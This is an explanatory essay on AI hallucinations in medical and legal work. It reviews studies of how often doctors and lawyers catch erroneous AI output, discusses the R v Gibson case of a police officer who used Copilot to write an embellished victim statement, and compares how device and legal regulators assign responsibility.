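| Search for legal arguments | Missing a good argument, invented authority | The lawyer who researches each idea | A lost argument or an hour on a dead end | Free brainstorming, then retrieval for each argument |
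| Short story | Contradictions in the plot | The writer | A scene that needs rewriting | A consistency check, with no factual filter |

Court citations can meet a strict standard with little work, because there are few of them and each points to a document that exists or doesn't. Checking whether the document supports the claim is harder to automate. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with inserted errors. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt and caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was only 55.0%. This implies that about 41% of its flags were correct, and the share would be lower for real briefs, which contain fewer errors. A checker like this could point a lawyer to possible errors, but the lawyer would still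 have to read the cited documents.

To check a medication line, the checker needs to know what the doctor and patient said, as well as what is medically plausible. AI reviewers are weakest when a drug is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested changes to what the reviewing model checked, how it answered, how many votes it got and how its prompt was worded, as well as using software to optimize the prompt. None of these changes made the model good enough at detecting omissions in a single note.

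A patient using a chatbot often has no one to check the answer, so $c$ may be close to zero and avoiding harm depends mostly on the model's own accuracy. That accuracy depends in turn on what the patient says. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 exam cases. Having the models gather facts through conversation changed their diagnostic accuracy by at most six percentage points, but accuracy fell markedly when simulated patients gave biased accounts. A patient convinced that chest pain is indigestion may describe it that way, so a score from neatly written cases probably overstates how well the chatbot will do.

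### How often professionals catch wrong output

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, they gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one fixed all four. epocrates reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

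The two-thirds figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose, because there were only four. It is still a reason for concern about AI scribes, whose notes get the same kind of review. If reviewers missed two-thirds of hallucinations, a 30-sentence note with the CREOLA error rate would go into the record with 0.29 hallucinations on average, down from 0.44 in the draft.

Two randomised trials tested diagnosis. In one, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases in the summer of 2025 and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original advice, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in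 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 doctors and GPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and traffic light based on three other models' assessments. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The doctors got both kinds of information together, so the trial doesn't show which helped. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because it flagged particular cases that needed a second look.

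Neither trial measured how often doctors catch errors in ordinary practice. Half of the cases in the altered sets contained an error, far more than a doctor would normally meet. Errors that frequent might make doctors suspicious sooner than rarer ones would.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment that shows how strong the second effect could be. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

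Checking can work much better than this. *For the record* cites a study in which clinicians' editing reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often look out of place, which may make them easier to catch than errors in a fluent AI draft. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

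Simply making doctors more suspicious of a model can also lead them to reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access must have missed or rejected much of its good advice.

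There seems to be no comparable trial with planted errors for practising lawyers. The nearest evidence comes from trials that measured law students' finished work. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) reports on a trial in which students using Vincent AI, the company's own research tool, produced fewer hallucinations than both students using OpenAI's o1-preview and students working without AI. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes a 2026 trial with about 100 students, in which those who used AI on their first memo wrote better memos and later did better without it. But when all of the students had 20 minutes to revise a memo with AI, many of the memos got slightly worse. This suggests that a check may work poorly if a lawyer leaves it until just before a deadline.

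Experience with fabricated citations may teach lawyers to check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had met fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never met one. But students who check more also find more fabrications, so the survey can't show which came first. Any such effect may also fade. LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI* describes a University of Wollongong study that found "verification drift", in which people start out cautious and gradually come to trust the polished answers.

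Incentives and warnings have had modest effects. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment at the Wharton School in which cash rewards and immediate feedback made people less likely to follow faulty AI answers, but many still did. In another experiment, at Boston University, researchers warned students that ChatGPT is bad at summarising academic sources and at complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries more often, but not its mathematics.

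### Professional tasks that need invention

Doctors and lawyers also need ideas that may turn out to be wrong. If missing a disease would do 50 times as much harm as testing for it unnecessarily, a doctor should want to see it on the list whenever its probability exceeds about 2%. A model that named only diagnoses it considered likely would leave out most of what makes the list useful. (A list of 60 remote possibilities would be useless for a different reason, since nobody could investigate them all.)

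A model that is allowed to suggest unlikely diagnoses still must not invent evidence for them. It can suggest that a confused patient has a rare autoimmune disease, but it can't support the idea with a rash that nobody recorded. Similarly, a lawyer may want ten unconventional arguments for why a landlord must return a deposit after a flood and can discard nine of them, but the precedents behind the tenth have to be real.

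A victim personal statement tells the court how a crime affected the victim, and nothing in it should be invented. In the 2026 English case *R v Jerome Gibson*, a police officer asked for invention in one. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes how he uploaded the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and asked it to write her statement. He quoted the sentencing guideline and told Copilot that he wanted the longest possible sentence and the most "tear-jerking" statement it could write.

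Gibson had pleaded guilty to offences including causing grievous bodily harm and making threats with a knife, and received 44 months in prison. The sentencing judge saw that the statement was overwrought and relied on only a few of its facts, such as Gibson wearing a balaclava and the victim fearing he meant to kill her. The Court of Appeal was satisfied that the victim had said these things in her interview and that the statement had not increased the sentence. But it called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that no police officer should prepare a witness statement this way. The police force removed the officer from frontline duties and began an investigation.

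A hallucination check might have found little wrong with the statement, because it drew on what the victim had said. A writer can choose the most upsetting true details, rearrange them and intensify the language without adding a false fact. That would be good craft in a novel, but a witness statement has to be the witness's own account. Dolan and Hill argue that the court's real objection was to the corruption of evidence, and that AI was merely the means.

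The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, has since recommended that people declare the use of AI in witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Witnesses of fact would declare that no AI tool had generated or influenced the substance of their statements (Bot Mutiny, *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian...*, 2026). A declaration makes more sense for witness statements than for legal briefs, because anyone can check a brief's citations but a reader can't tell from a statement alone whether the words came from the witness.

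### Can greater accuracy lead to misplaced trust?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) argues that pursuing accuracy alone can make hallucinations more harmful. In what it calls the "accuracy paradox", people come to trust a model that is usually right, so they stop questioning it and miss its remaining errors. The paper objects to regulators and companies treating accuracy as a sufficient goal, not to making models more accurate. It calls for models to express uncertainty and for regulators to also consider manipulation and the loss of diverse viewpoints. The statement in *Gibson* supports part of this argument, because a test of factual accuracy would have missed the statement's main fault.

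Some evidence suggests that expecting fewer errors leads to less checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had one AI model check financial drafts written by another. When the researchers told the checking model that 3% of drafts had errors, although the true rate was 30%, it looked up about seven fewer figures. The model caught more of the faulty drafts when it looked up more figures, from 32% with one lookup to 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may react differently, but the radiologists who had seen ten correct suggestions in a row were also easy to mislead.

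Whether the paradox increases total harm depends on how well people were checking before. If a new model halves the error rate, more errors will get through only if the share that people miss more than doubles. A lawyer who used to miss 5% of false citations would let more through if that share rose to 11%. The doctors in Biro's experiment already missed two-thirds of errors, so even if they stopped checking altogether, halving the errors would reduce the number that got through by a quarter. A patient who checks nothing benefits from every error removed, unless the improvement leads the patient to rely on the model for riskier questions.

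The paradox is therefore a good reason to protect careful checking where it exists, but not to accept a less accurate chatbot. The trial with GPT-5.1 also suggests that people can know a model's accuracy and still use it well if they are warned about the particular answers that look doubtful. Over many years, the loss of skill could matter more. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge quoted in Bot Mutiny, worries that people will gradually become unable to tell when a machine is wrong.

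The case for strict accuracy duties is strongest when an error harms someone who had no chance to check it. Li and colleagues mention a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself and was falsely told that he had murdered his children. If a stranger had asked and believed the answer, the man could not have protected himself, however careful he was. European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and several data protection authorities apply this principle to language models. Sweden's authority points to retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review as ways to comply.

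*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) adds that hallucination is a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch, which changes who should bear responsibility for it. A company that knows its product invents facts can measure and reduce the problem with far less effort than millions of users would need to check every answer. But holding companies equally responsible for every false sentence would push developers toward vague answers and, without an exception for fiction, toward duller stories.

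### What regulators of devices and lawyers require

Medical device regulators mostly examine the product. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. If it is a device, the maker must assess the risks, reduce them and show that the remaining risks are acceptable. ISO 14971, the international standard for this process, combines the probability of harm with its severity, much as the formula above does. It sets no maximum error rate, so the maker must set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. A tool with high average accuracy can therefore be unacceptable if its rare errors kill people.

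Legal regulators hold the lawyer who uses an AI tool responsible, and the company that sells the tool doesn't have to prove its accuracy to a regulator first. LeanLaw's *The 'Hallucination' Problem* describes Formal Opinion 512 of the American Bar Association, under which lawyers remain fully responsible for work they produce with AI and must verify it independently. The opinion is guidance, but courts impose a similar duty on everyone who signs a filing. Neither the opinion nor the courts' duty sets an acceptable hallucination rate, so a lawyer who files one false citation can't excuse it by showing that the tool is right 99.9% of the time.

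Each approach has a gap that the other could help to fill. The duty on lawyers covers every document but depends on people catching errors. Device rules require evidence before a product reaches patients, but only if the product counts as a device. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Some products that do count as devices also reach patients without outside review. NHS England's 2025 guidance says that AI scribes that use generative AI to summarise are likely to be devices, but several are registered in the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products. Both situations rely heavily on a doctor's review, but the doctors in Biro's experiment sent most of the erroneous replies without correcting the errors.
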